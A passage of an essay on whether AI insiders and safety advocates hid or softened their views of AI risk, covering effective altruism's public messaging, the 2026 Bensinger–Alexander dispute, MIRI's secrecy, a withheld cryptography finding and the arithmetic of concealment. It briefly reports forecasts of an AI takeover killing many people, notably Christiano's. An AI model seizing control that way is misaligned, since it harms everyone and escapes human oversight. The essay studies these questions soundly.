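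The trial revealed much less about what any of these people think of the danger. Musk's lawyer wanted an expert to testify that AI could end humanity, and the judge refused to allow it, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

### The two faces of effective altruism

Some critics accuse effective altruism as a whole of hiding its aim. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, argues that from the beginning the public and new recruits heard mostly about global poverty and charities that hand out mosquito nets, while the movement's committed core cared most about preventing human extinction, and about AI in particular.

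Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without taking part. The study uses 4,836 public texts, selected from more than 12,000. About a quarter came from three discussion forums. The rest included handbooks, tax forms, talks, grant databases and old versions of web pages, from more than 233 organisations and about 90 leading figures. Gleiberman interviewed nobody. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which does much to shape the movement's public image, advises members to consult it before they talk to journalists or researchers. Gleiberman therefore expected forum posts to be more candid than interviews.

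The texts show early concern about AI. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote in 2012 that new members tended to start out worried about poverty or animals and were often won over later by arguments about extinction. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has put AI and other threats to humanity at the top of its list of problems since 2016. That year Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also made AI safety a priority. Gleiberman calls the pattern a funnel, in which work on poverty earns the movement credibility and brings in recruits, some of whom then move on to work on extinction risks.

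Gleiberman describes the second agenda as "hidden in plain sight". Everything in the study was on the open internet, and a newcomer could have found most of it in an evening. The public introductions may still have misled people by omission, because there is good evidence that they left people with a false idea of the movement. Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2020 that even supporters widely misunderstood effective altruism. A year earlier, MacAskill had written that the Centre's understanding of it was quite different from that of many critics and members of the public. Both remarks show that the leaders knew about the misunderstanding, but they were also published attempts to correct it, which would be odd if the leaders had wanted it to continue.

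A defender of the movement can reply that the ambiguity lies in the idea of doing good. People who set out to do the most good have to decide whether to count people not yet born, and how to compare a small, certain benefit with a slim chance of an enormous one. They will disagree about these things even if they accept the same slogan, without anyone having planned it. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism deliberately leaves open which causes matter most. On this view, his 2012 remark describes how people change their minds when they hear an argument.

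The reply explains why the same words could honestly cover two projects, but not why someone who thought AI mattered most would write an introduction mostly about poverty. The most telling documents here are the many guides Gleiberman lists that coach members on how to present the movement to different listeners. They show deliberate choices about emphasis, but almost any persuader starts with what the listener already cares about, and the guides alone don't show an intent to mislead.

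Gleiberman's larger claim, that the core agenda is transhumanism, is weaker. Transhumanists want to use technology to escape human limits, for example by ending death or moving minds into computers. Several of them were among the first to write about extinction from AI, and effective altruists took up their arguments. But a person can fear AI without wanting to escape human limits, so sharing that fear is not evidence that effective altruists are pursuing transhumanism.

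The gap between the two faces has narrowed since the study appeared. 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus on the arrival of human-level AI, so anyone who goes to it for career advice now learns this from its own stated strategy.

### How worried people say they are

People inside AI safety argue most bitterly about risk beliefs. Others besides Leahy and Gabe have accused insiders of hiding theirs. In spring 2026, Rob Bensinger started the fullest public argument about the facts. He had worked for thirteen years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone.

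When someone asked Bensinger on X what bad things effective altruists had done about AI, he described three attitudes, which he attributed to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and a loosely defined group around Open Philanthropy. He said they would not speculate about dangers that nobody could yet observe. They wanted proof that alignment was hopeless before they would act on the possibility, yet assumed without proof that governments could not cooperate. And he said they coordinated to play down their fears, to avoid looking alarmist and save their influence for later. Only the last of these is an accusation of concealment. The first two are complaints about how people reason, and don't imply that they hid anything.

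Scott Alexander, the blogger whose post had reached Musk ten years earlier, replied that this wasn't true. Apart from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster who had been one of the movement's big donors, he had not seen effective altruists lie or equivocate much, or even be very shy about their beliefs. He pointed to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. According to Alexander, Karnofsky had put the chance of catastrophe at 50% on his personal blog, called the situation terrifying, and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development until developers could make a very strong case that it was safe to continue.

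Amodei had also voiced his fears in public, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to hide them. At an event in Washington in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". At Davos the following January, he said he wished the world had five to ten years before human-level AI arrived, but that it was very hard to agree on an enforceable slowdown with geopolitical adversaries. He thought that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the leading Western laboratories could work out a slower pace among themselves.

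Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, thought Bensinger and Alexander were both wrong about much. He knew Open Philanthropy's AI staff well and said they had never pressured him to play down his concerns. He called the accusation of coordinated silence somewhere between a straw man and plain confusion. But he thought Bensinger's account of how people reason was a reasonable description of some things Anthropic's leaders say. He also acknowledged that some effective altruists equivocate, though he said Open Philanthropy's AI staff did so less than many others.

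Shlegeris also believed that Amodei sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%. The AI staff at Open Philanthropy generally put it higher. Amodei's 25% is compatible with the lower figure, because things can go very badly in other ways. Alexander's impression was that Amodei assigns a fairly high risk to something like a permanent dictatorship. Shlegeris thought that Amodei's low estimate was indefensible, which makes his belief in its sincerity more credible, because a critic who wanted to embarrass Amodei would gain more by saying that he secretly agreed with MIRI.

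Much of the quarrel comes from real differences of belief. MIRI's staff think an AI takeover is likely, and Amodei apparently does not. When he speaks more calmly than they do about alignment, he is mostly reporting what he thinks. Bensinger considers Amodei's doubts about an agreement with China harmful and self-fulfilling, but Amodei has never hidden them.

Bensinger made a better case in his second reply, which was about emphasis. He said he had never meant that Anthropic's leaders had said nothing frightening. His concern was the average message, weighted by how prominently the company displayed it. Amodei gave his 25% figure because an interviewer asked him for a number, and Anthropic did not put it on its front page. Few people outside the field would know that "really, really badly" might include the deaths of most of humanity. Neither side counted the company's statements, so the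 claim about the average is an impression, but nobody in the exchange disputed that the calmer messages were more prominent.

Bensinger also quoted July 2023 testimony in which Amodei told lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them hard to legislate about, and that it might be best to approach them indirectly, by working on nearer ones. Bensinger thought that someone who expected powerful AI so soon could not honestly call the danger distant. A few weeks after the testimony, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that within two or three years an AI might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked with it for an hour. He was not forecasting catastrophe, and he might sincerely have thought that the worst dangers lay much further off. But a senator who heard "distant" would probably not have guessed how soon Amodei expected AI to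 reach that level. Of all Bensinger's examples, this comes closest to misleading by omission, and it was nearly three years old when he cited it.

Early in 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, criticised Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for implying that Anthropic had the technical problem covered, and guessed that many of the company's safety staff did not believe this. Hubinger later admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, which supports the guess about the staff. It is little evidence of what Amodei believed, since he may have been more hopeful than his employees.

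Bensinger apologised for seeming to condemn everyone who had ever worked at Open Philanthropy, and agreed that many of its staff held very reasonable views. He called his description of the group needlessly confusing and sloppy, and regretted mixing his own sarcastic criticisms into his summary of what other people thought. He said that Karnofsky's public statements had not been his main target, and that he thought effective altruism's overall effect on the danger from AI was slightly more likely to be good than bad. He did not retract his criticism of Anthropic or his claim that a habit of caginess and reassurance had damaged the public discussion. Alexander withdrew the charge that MIRI had a strategy of undermining other safety advocates, and agreed that Amodei does not regard an AI takeover as very plausible.

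Bensinger also accused Anthropic of lying when it presented its safety policy as binding and when it told investors that it would not speed up AI progress. He offered no evidence that the company's leaders were insincere at the time, and leaders can abandon a policy they once believed in.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, defended part of the original accusation. He thought it fitted Anthropic's leaders and the current heads of Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. He also remembered Ajeya Cotra, one of the foundation's researchers, saying things in that spirit some years before. He was about 75% confident that written examples existed, but said finding them would take a long time, and he produced none. Shlegeris remembered nothing of the kind. Habryka also claimed that the foundation had stopped funding grantees, including his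 own organisation, because they would not be strategic in their public statements. Shlegeris agreed it was a pity that Habryka's group had lost its funding but rejected his account of the foundation's conduct.

None of them produced anything like Brockman's notes, and nobody showed a message in which a person gave friends one estimate and the public a lower one. The claim that people around Open Philanthropy deliberately hid their fears therefore rests on the memories and impressions of people who disagree, and Karnofsky's public record counts against it.

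### Secrets that come with a notice

MIRI has openly practised secrecy on a large scale. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares, said that most of its research would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. One reason was that work on the foundations of AI might help others build more powerful systems. Another was that researchers think more freely if they needn't worry about what would happen if each new idea got out.

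MIRI was unusually open about keeping its research secret, but outsiders could not judge whether the work was any good, so donors mostly had to trust the people doing it. In 2020 MIRI announced that the research had largely failed and would no longer be its main effort. Supporters learned the outcome without ever seeing most of the results. MIRI did not keep its beliefs about AI risk secret, and in 2025 Nate Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

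A much weightier case began on 5 December 2026. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding the methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, that newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected, and that they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

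Outsiders need not rely entirely on the companies' word here. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency saw no immediate threat. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged that the most sensitive government networks make the same switch faster.

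The companies had good reason to treat this finding differently from one Anthropic published in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so its designers were able to withdraw it the next day, but the cryptography of the whole internet can't be withdrawn that quickly.

Even so, rivals learned from the announcement that there is a weakness to find and that an AI model can find it, which makes an expensive search look worthwhile. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, so anyone searching could rule it out. The companies could have avoided this only by saying nothing in public, which would have given the banks and firms that must replace their cryptography less reason to hurry.

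### The cases side by side

| Case | What the insider held back | From whom | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's email, 2016 | That openness helped hiring and need not last | Recruits and the public | At worst misleading by omission | The email itself; nothing on what recruits believed |
| Brockman's notes, 2017 | Doubts about staying a nonprofit | Musk | Disputed: a lie or careful reticence | Private notes; the court dismissed the case because Musk sued too late |
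| Altman and the safety board | That lawyers had not cleared a model to skip review | Murati | Alleged lie | Murati's sworn testimony |
| Musk and the pause letter, 2023 | That he was starting an AI company | Readers of the letter | Misleading by omission | Musk's answers in court |
| Effective altruism's two faces | How much the core cared about AI | Newcomers and the public | Emphasis; arguably misleading by omission | Thousands of public texts in Gleiberman's study; weak on intent |
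| Staff around Open Philanthropy | How worried they were | The public and policymakers | Alleged reticence | Conflicting memories; Karnofsky's public warnings count against it |
| Anthropic's leaders | How soon and how severe the danger might be | Lawmakers and the public | Emphasis; in the 2023 testimony, arguably misleading by omission | Public statements; much of the gap is real disagreement |
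| MIRI's research, from 2018 | Technical results | Everyone outside | Open secrecy | Its own announcement |
| Cryptographic findings, 2026 | The algorithms and the methods of attack | Everyone except governments | Open secrecy | The joint statement; confirmation from Britain's cybersecurity agency |

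## The argument among AI safety advocates over careful speech

Apart from a few alleged lies, the insiders in these cases mostly said true things and left others out. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether that is good enough, even when they agree that advanced AI could kill a great many people.

In 2023 Leahy and Gabe described a line of reasoning they kept hearing in private. People told them that it would be great if progress towards human-level AI stopped, but that this won't happen, so they would ask for something feasible instead. These people said that if they also admitted what they really wanted, they would fall outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that people in politics treat as respectable, and nobody would listen to their feasible request. They would therefore be tactical but tell no outright lies. Leahy and Gabe called this lying anyway, and several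 replies followed.

### Asking for less than you want

Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. A commenter under Leahy and Gabe's post on the Effective Altruism Forum saw nothing dishonest in this unless the campaigner misstates her preference elsewhere. Similarly, a person could think that a perfect society would pause AI and still promote a weaker policy as the best one available. Another commenter compared such people to campaigners who call for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be even better.

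The weaker policy at issue was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities as they improve and to hold back if its precautions are inadequate. Leahy and Gabe thought many people publicly praised these policies but privately wanted all AI progress to stop.

The comparisons depend on what listeners already know. A legislator assumes that a union asking for $15 would gladly take $20. In 2023 few legislators would have assumed that someone recommending company safety policies would rather stop the research altogether. The commenter who brought up nuclear weapons conceded that there was probably less common knowledge about AI.

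The same commenter made a better argument, that many of the accused did not believe what Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. To show how this was possible, the commenter gave hasty estimates of the chance of catastrophe: 35% without new policies, 25% if the US president ordered a pause in 2024 on training ever larger models, 5% if Congress created a good regulator to enforce something like the companies' safety policies, and 3% with a full international halt that also covered chips and lasted at least ten years. Someone with these estimates can honestly campaign for the regulator, because it reduces the risk far more than the pause does and nearly as much as the full halt, which nobody can get.

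The 5% figure is conditional on a good law. A third commenter doubted that such a policy would ever make a company stop, because without objective tests that everyone had agreed to, its managers could always say that the danger was only fairly high and that stopping alone wouldn't help.

One participant in the thread said he would press a magic button to stop progress towards human-level AI for 50 years, but thought it a mistake to pressure everyone else to say the same. He compared this to climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that the risk was real. He thought pressure on them to say that shrinking the economy would solve the problem had hurt the cause, even though magically halving consumption probably would solve it.

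### What blunt talk can cost

Another commenter talked to a number of people in or near AI policy while evaluating grants. Many of them argued for regulation by warning that someone could use AI to make a biological weapon. They sincerely feared this, but the commenter guessed that most of them feared an AI takeover more and didn't mention it because doing so would hurt their credibility. He had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who admitted to fearing a takeover and lost standing as a result.

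He also described how one person's bluntness can hurt others. Some enthusiastic newcomers get a meeting with congressional staff and propose a licensing scheme for AI. They don't know which coalitions matter or what could pass, and the staff listen politely and laugh about it afterwards. Six months later an established think tank proposes something similar, but the staff already think of it as the fools' idea. Policy professionals call this poisoning the well, and it makes them wary of newcomers who might talk too freely.

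The commenter did not count any of these omissions as lies, but he said it would be a lie to answer a direct question in a way that implied less risk than one believed in. Someone replied with an example from a Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, what risk human-like AI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, called it a very difficult question, and recommended outside audits and controls on computing power, which he thought worthwhile regardless. The replier believed that Matheny was privately more worried, and concluded that people don't become candid when asked directly.

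Another commenter thought calling "I don't know" a lie was a stretch, and it may well be a truthful answer to a question about likelihood. But if Matheny did think a catastrophe was quite possible, he could also have said so without giving a number.

Careful speakers also say that quiet work gets results. In 2025 a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that most of the concrete progress on the worst risks, including controls on chip exports and the companies' own safety policies, had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. The grantmaker privately held a view close to MIRI's, but was less sure of it after giving weight to other experts' opinions. Seeing a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle, the grantmaker also wanted people who held MIRI's view to argue for it "loudly and repeatedly".

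People who work at AI companies have more to lose by speaking. In 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind explained why he would not publicly call for a ban on superintelligence. He doubted that governments would agree to one or carry it out well. He thought his research and his influence inside the company reduced the danger. He also thought a public call would either go unnoticed or annoy the colleagues he needed to persuade. Companies usually let staff give interviews only if they trust them to be careful, and press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. He thought the public should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind.

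He admitted that some listeners might draw false conclusions from his interviews, but said this was worth it. This is an unusually frank defence of misleading by omission. The defence would be stronger if most listeners knew the rule he thinks they should apply.

### Whether early warnings fed the race

In the spring 2026 exchange, Bensinger accused effective altruists and Anthropic's leaders of being too strategic, and Scott Alexander replied that MIRI should have been more strategic itself. He said that MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders, got Altman and Musk interested in AI, and built up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. By his account, it had told some of the worst people in the world that AI would be enormously powerful and that early investors would be ahead. MIRI did add that the technology would then destroy the world, but Alexander thought a more careful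 organisation might have foreseen that investors would pay less attention to that part.

According to Alexander, MIRI made the danger worse by honestly saying what it thought. That would be a more serious harm than a lost meeting in Washington.

Bensinger denied that MIRI was to blame. Shlegeris, who had just told Bensinger he should be ashamed of his own post, called Alexander's point "quite unfair", and Habryka called it absurd. Habryka added that Alexander had been writing about AI at about the same time as MIRI.

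It is hard to say how much the warnings mattered. Talk of superintelligence reached the founders of OpenAI, who shared Alexander's own blog post among themselves in 2016. But they might have gone into AI even if nobody had warned them, and others might have built the same systems anyway. Bensinger had said that he was usually a little sceptical of blaming people for worsening the race, since someone else might have done it in their place. He made an exception for effective altruists because their views and talents were so unusual, but MIRI's were arguably just as unusual in 2010.

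Even if Alexander is right about the history, that history is a poor argument for playing down the danger now. By his account, the damage came from investors hearing about AI's power and missing the warning. An adviser who tells people that AI will transform the economy, but not that it might kill them, repeats only the part that investors heard.

### Sebo on harmless secrets

If the warnings did draw people into the race, a true idea about AI was an information hazard. The philosopher Jeff Sebo thinks effective altruism has to handle some such ideas and can do so without much harm.

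Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, begins with the old worry that trying to do the most good may not be the best way to do it. A utilitarian can accept this, since a moral theory may be true even if people do better not to believe it. But Sebo treats effective altruism as a shared practical project, which fails if carrying it out defeats its purpose.

Some indirect reasoning is normal in any project, since a footballer who thought about winning the World Cup before every pass would play badly. Sebo sees three ways in which effective altruism could go further than this and become esoteric:

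- **Very indirect reasoning.** Hardly anyone in the movement would ever think about doing the most good, although the movement claimed to be about that. Sebo compares this to an astronomy club that calls itself a string theory club because string theory may lie at the foundation of astronomy. People who joined might feel misled.
- **Systematic deception.** A few people could pursue the aim responsibly, while most would calculate badly and ignore other people's rights. The few might then have to keep the project secret, or even reject it in public. Such a secret is costly to keep, it stops the movement growing, and somebody will probably leak it.
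- **Systematic self-deception.** Nobody could pursue the aim responsibly, so even the people who believed in it would have to talk themselves out of it. That is difficult, because people can't change their beliefs at will, and one false belief tends to lead to others.

Sebo hypothesises, though he says he cannot fully defend it, that effective altruism needs a moderate amount of all three and that this is "not particularly problematic". He thinks some facts about AI and biosecurity would clearly threaten security if published, and that people who know them should keep them secret. He thinks some values are hazardous too. Longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future, could help someone rationalise certain harm to people alive today for a possible benefit to vastly more beings later. He would still teach it, but together with respect for rights and warnings against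 crude calculation. The self-deception he has in mind is also mild, as when a parent believes in theory that family life is partly a means to doing good but doesn't see it that way in daily life.

Very little of Sebo's argument supports the careful speakers in Washington. He defends hiding facts that someone could use as a weapon, and putting dangerous values in context. He does not discuss the adviser who says nothing about an AI takeover because a senator might laugh at her. Her estimate of the risk is not much use to a terrorist, and withholding it mainly protects her own influence. She may use that influence well, but Sebo's argument doesn't show that she will.

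### The case for saying what you think

Leahy and Gabe complained mostly about how other people's silence affected them. When they told politicians and investors that AI progress should stop, they often heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed. They thought this was untrue, and that people believed it because so many advocates praised company safety policies more loudly than they stated their own fears. Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Christiano led, had called its version of such a policy a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

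Even the defender who offered the estimates agreed that the center would have done better to say that its conclusion was not obvious. Another commenter put the objection more strongly, arguing that when an organisation calls its proposal pragmatic and never discusses whether the alternatives would be safer, readers are left thinking that nobody sensible supports those alternatives.

On this view, each cautious person makes it harder for the next to be candid. Leahy and Gabe imagined the reverse, in which Christiano's center and Open Philanthropy would say that AI progress should stop and that there was otherwise more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. Safety staff at the companies would repeat this, followed by any leaders who agreed, and the group would work openly towards a shared goal. Leahy and Gabe admitted that people who spoke up would suffer for it at first.

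They also asked whether you should be honest even if you think honesty increases the chance of doom, and answered yes. They presented this as a choice between duty and consequences, but most of their reasons are about consequences. They argued that tactical speech has more side effects than the speaker expects, hurts allies he doesn't know he has, and teaches people around him that lying is acceptable. A consequentialist who distrusts her own calculations could accept all of these reasons and adopt their rule.

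In a follow-up post he wrote alone, Gabe defined lying more broadly, as communicating anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By this definition, people can lie by omission, by misdirection or even by accident. He accepted that some lies are justified, such as lying to a would-be murderer. He wanted liars to face some consequences, but not expulsion from the community. He thought the standard should be much higher when human extinction was at stake.

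Gabe's most interesting claim was about honest people in groups. Newcomers to any organisation raise reasonable concerns, and over the years the organisation builds up a stock of replies. A reply only has to satisfy newcomers, so it may survive without being true. Newcomers then repeat it to outsiders in good faith. This is a plausible account of how a company full of sincere people could reassure the public too much. But Gabe counts it as lying, and under his definition an honest forecaster who is predictably too optimistic is also a liar. That removes a distinction his earlier complaint with Leahy needs. They had accused people of knowing better, which is a much more serious charge than being predictably wrong.

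Bensinger argued in 2026 that society can make sense of a debate when participants blurt out what they think, or at least have simple motives, such as wanting to make money or wanting their party to win. Listeners can allow for those motives, but they can't easily allow for specialists who shade what they say for complicated strategic reasons that listeners don't know. He wanted such specialists either to give their full opinion or to leave the conversation. He said that they had repeatedly misjudged what the public would accept, and that ordinary people he and his colleagues talked to responded to the danger more sensibly than effective altruists did.

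The DeepMind researcher's position is an example of what worried Soares. Soares told the researcher that elected officials notice what company staff leave out. He argued that a company that says there is a lot of risk gives a very different impression from one whose staff say "please shut everyone down, including us". He thought it would have an effect if even a dozen respected people in one laboratory said this. If a company barred its safety researchers from mentioning in interviews that they wished the world would stop, he thought they should consider resigning and giving the ban as their reason.

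### Soares's argument for courage

Soares made the fullest case that candour also works better. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves into a superintelligence that wiped people out, perhaps starting within three years.

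Soares used "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, which he thought people could do politely. A speaker would meet his standard by saying "I'm not talking about a tiny risk" and then telling listeners that AI is their most likely cause of death. A speaker who mainly fears superintelligence would fall short by saying that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. So would a speaker who thinks the chance of disaster is large but asks people to care about a very small one.

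His main example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction. They did not, the legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary new industry. He asked why people who really thought everyone was going to die would propose annual paperwork. He recognised that the episode fitted both explanations.

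Nate Soares thought the reception of his book with Yudkowsky was better evidence. Before publication, they had asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. The drafter of SB 1047 said the endorsements slightly undermined his view of what was respectable to say.

The sample is small, and a reader pointed out that Soares had surely worked hard to get strong endorsements. He acknowledged some failures, saying that most people in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, including some who praised the book in private. That last fact supports both sides, because it shows that politicians were more worried than they let on but still saw a downside to saying so.

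Shlegeris doubted the argument about the bill. He said a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares replied that he would have written a different bill, openly aimed at preventing extinction. As far as he could remember, he had told the drafters that such a bill was less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight. So the two men were partly judging the bill by different goals.

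Shlegeris also thought that opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that people who spoke bluntly had spent the years since then laying the groundwork for that change. But a commenter who had helped write a report, mostly in 2023, recalled fierce resistance to including words like "extinction" and thought that pushing too hard then would have backfired. By 2025, the commenter thought, people no longer had to choose between being honest and being effective.

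The best evidence for Soares's position in the thread came from someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a campaign group. This person had expected people who joined for other reasons to come to fear extinction, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. PauseAI's material went out to a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art, and nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright did little better. The activist now thought the group should lead with extinction in everything it did. The evidence is limited to a few failed campaigns by one organisation, but those campaigns directly tried leading with the more palatable worry.

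Some readers thought Soares hadn't gone far enough. Geoffrey Miller argued that if advocates believe AI companies are endangering everyone's children, they should call the people who work there evil, because otherwise nobody will think they mean it. Another reader compared the attitudes of some laboratory staff to those of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. A safety researcher at OpenAI, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, called such comparisons abhorrent and said they made him less willing to talk to the people who drew them. Soares let the argument run for a while, then asked people to keep to the question of courage.

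### What Christiano said in 2023 and 2026

Leahy and Gabe wrote in 2023 that "the loudest silence is from Paul Christiano", and that companies were using his safety policies to make the AI race look responsible. Christiano replied in the comments that he did not think he had ever hidden his views about the dangers of AI or the advantages of going more slowly. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected such coordination to require clearer evidence of risk.

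In Toronto in November 2026, Christiano called his opening warning of an AI takeover "the most important sentence" of his lectures. According to Wells, he called the prospect terrible and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the risk of a takeover within three years near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps.

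Asked about the companies' work on better algorithms, he said, "I think they should stop that right now," according to Constantin. In his interview with Patel, he argued that they should pause this work until they can protect their models and research secrets from thieves.

That is close to what Leahy and Gabe asked of him, though they wanted all progress to stop and he wants to pause one kind of research until a condition is met. His position now does not show that he was hiding anything in 2023. He said then that he expected a slowdown to need clearer evidence, and AI systems have improved enormously since, so he may simply have changed his mind.

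Advocates on both sides can use him as an example. He has made one of the most alarming public forecasts of anyone in the field while sitting on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which suggests that insiders can say more than they suppose. But people listened partly because of his record as a researcher and an official, and a careful speaker would say that caution is meant to build such a record. Nobody can know what would have happened if he had given the same lecture in 2023, or whether he would have believed it then.

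### Where the two sides part

The advocates disagreed about what a legislator would infer from their silence, though almost none of them defended telling him something false. One commenter objected to Leahy and Gabe's definition with the example of the iron supplements he takes once a week. If he doesn't mention them in a short conversation, people will predictably believe he doesn't take them, and nobody, he argued, would call that a lie. He appealed to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect speakers to tell them what is relevant. By that standard, silence misleads only people who would have expected to hear the missing fact. Few people expect to hear about supplements, but a senator who asks an AI risk specialist what worries her has good reason to think he is hearing her main worry.

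One easy remedy, which a commenter proposed in 2023, is for an organisation to state both what it would ideally like and what it is currently asking for. The defender of the safety policies agreed that this would often be good, but did not want a norm of punishing people who failed to do it. Soares suggested something similar for private meetings, where an adviser can tell a senator what she believes, say that he needn't agree, and offer to work with him where their interests overlap.

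Each side also says the other makes its work harder. One side says Leahy and Gabe look like extremists because moderates who agree with them keep quiet, and the other says policy professionals lose credibility when newcomers are reckless. Both complaints can be true. Which one matters more depends partly on whether the Overton window moves when people speak up or mainly when AI improves. Soares and Shlegeris compared their recollections of Washington but could not settle that question.

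Advocates also disagree about how well anyone can predict an audience's reaction. The commenter who worried about poisoning the well thought policy professionals probably knew how officials would react, since they had far more experience than he did. Soares suspected that many of them mistake their own discomfort at saying something strange for evidence that it would go badly. They rarely find out whether it would, because they rarely say it. Soares's own evidence is skewed toward receptive officials, because those who dislike blunt talk about extinction are less likely to have dinner with him.

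Some of the disagreement is about AI and has little to do with honesty. A person who thinks the current course has a 90% chance of killing everyone loses little by demanding a stop, even if governments carry it out clumsily. Someone who thinks the chance is 25% has more to lose from a bad stop. One commenter with roughly that view compared the demand to that of the Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime was ridiculous and must end. He thought they were right in a sense, but that the regime could end in many ways, some much worse than others. He therefore felt he could not honestly say "this should stop" without saying what should replace it. Another reader replied that people like him often leave outsiders thinking they prefer to carry on, when they would stop if they could. The commenter agreed that he had sometimes made that mistake, and said he was trying to say more consistently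 that he wished people wouldn't pursue the current course.

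## Whether concealment achieves its purpose

Soares and Shlegeris relied on memory when they argued about the effects of plain speech in Washington. An insider who judges acts only by their results might hope to settle the matter with arithmetic. About 8 billion people are alive. If a lie to the right legislator cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, it saves 800,000 lives on average across all possible outcomes. Few lies have that much in their favour, so this one looks justified.

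The multiplication is correct, but it compares the lie with doing nothing. The insider could also tell the legislator the truth, which would change the risk by an amount he doesn't know. If the lie would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points and the truth would cut it by 0.02, choosing the lie means 800,000 more expected deaths. The stakes multiply the effects of honesty as much as those of deception, so they favour neither. Only the difference between the two effects matters, and nobody can measure a difference of one in ten thousand when informed people's estimates of the risk itself differ by a factor of ten.

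### When the secret gets out

Sidgwick excused some acts only if they stayed secret, and the sum leaves out the chance that this one won't. Suppose the secret cuts the risk by 0.01 points if it lasts. If it comes out, it raises the risk by 0.03 points, because legislators stop believing warnings from anyone in AI safety. Call the chance of exposure *q*. The expected change in risk, in percentage points, is then:

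−0.01 × (1 − *q*) + 0.03 × *q* = −0.01 + 0.04*q*

Concealment lowers the risk only while this is negative, which means while *q* is below 25%.

Whether concealment achieves its purpose depends a great deal on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 0.5% chance every year of giving it away, on purpose or by accident. The chance that ten people all keep it for five years is 0.995^50, or about 78%, so the chance of exposure is about 22%. Concealment still saves lives in expectation, but about 90,000 instead of 800,000. If a hundred people know, the chance of exposure is about 92%, and the insider should expect concealment to lose more than two million lives.

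All these inputs are imaginary, and real leak rates are hard to find because a successful secret leaves no record. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated some from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis; and the FBI's reliance on unsound forensic tests. He used the number of people involved and the years before exposure to estimate each person's yearly chance of leaking, which was about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. The imaginary 0.5% is about twenty times his highest figure and more than a thousand times his lowest.

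| Yearly chance that each person leaks | Exposure within five years, ten people | Exposure within five years, a hundred people |
|---|---|---|
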